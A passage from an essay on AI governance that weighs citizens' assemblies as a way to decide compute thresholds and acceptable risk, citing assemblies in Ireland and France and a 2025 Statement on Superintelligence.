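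They are right about the evaluators. But Beijing might not trust an assembly either, and Chinese members might not be able to speak freely in one. A global assembly would also have no parliament to turn its recommendations into law. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, a convention of 150 citizens made detailed proposals on climate change, but the government and parliament weakened many of them.

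Randomly chosen citizens are also no better placed than legislators to choose between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. They could more usefully decide how much risk people should have to accept, and for what benefits. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would lift its ban only with strong public support but doesn't say who would judge whether that support exists. A citizens' assembly could judge this, if governments agreed in advance to keep the ban until the assembly had decided.
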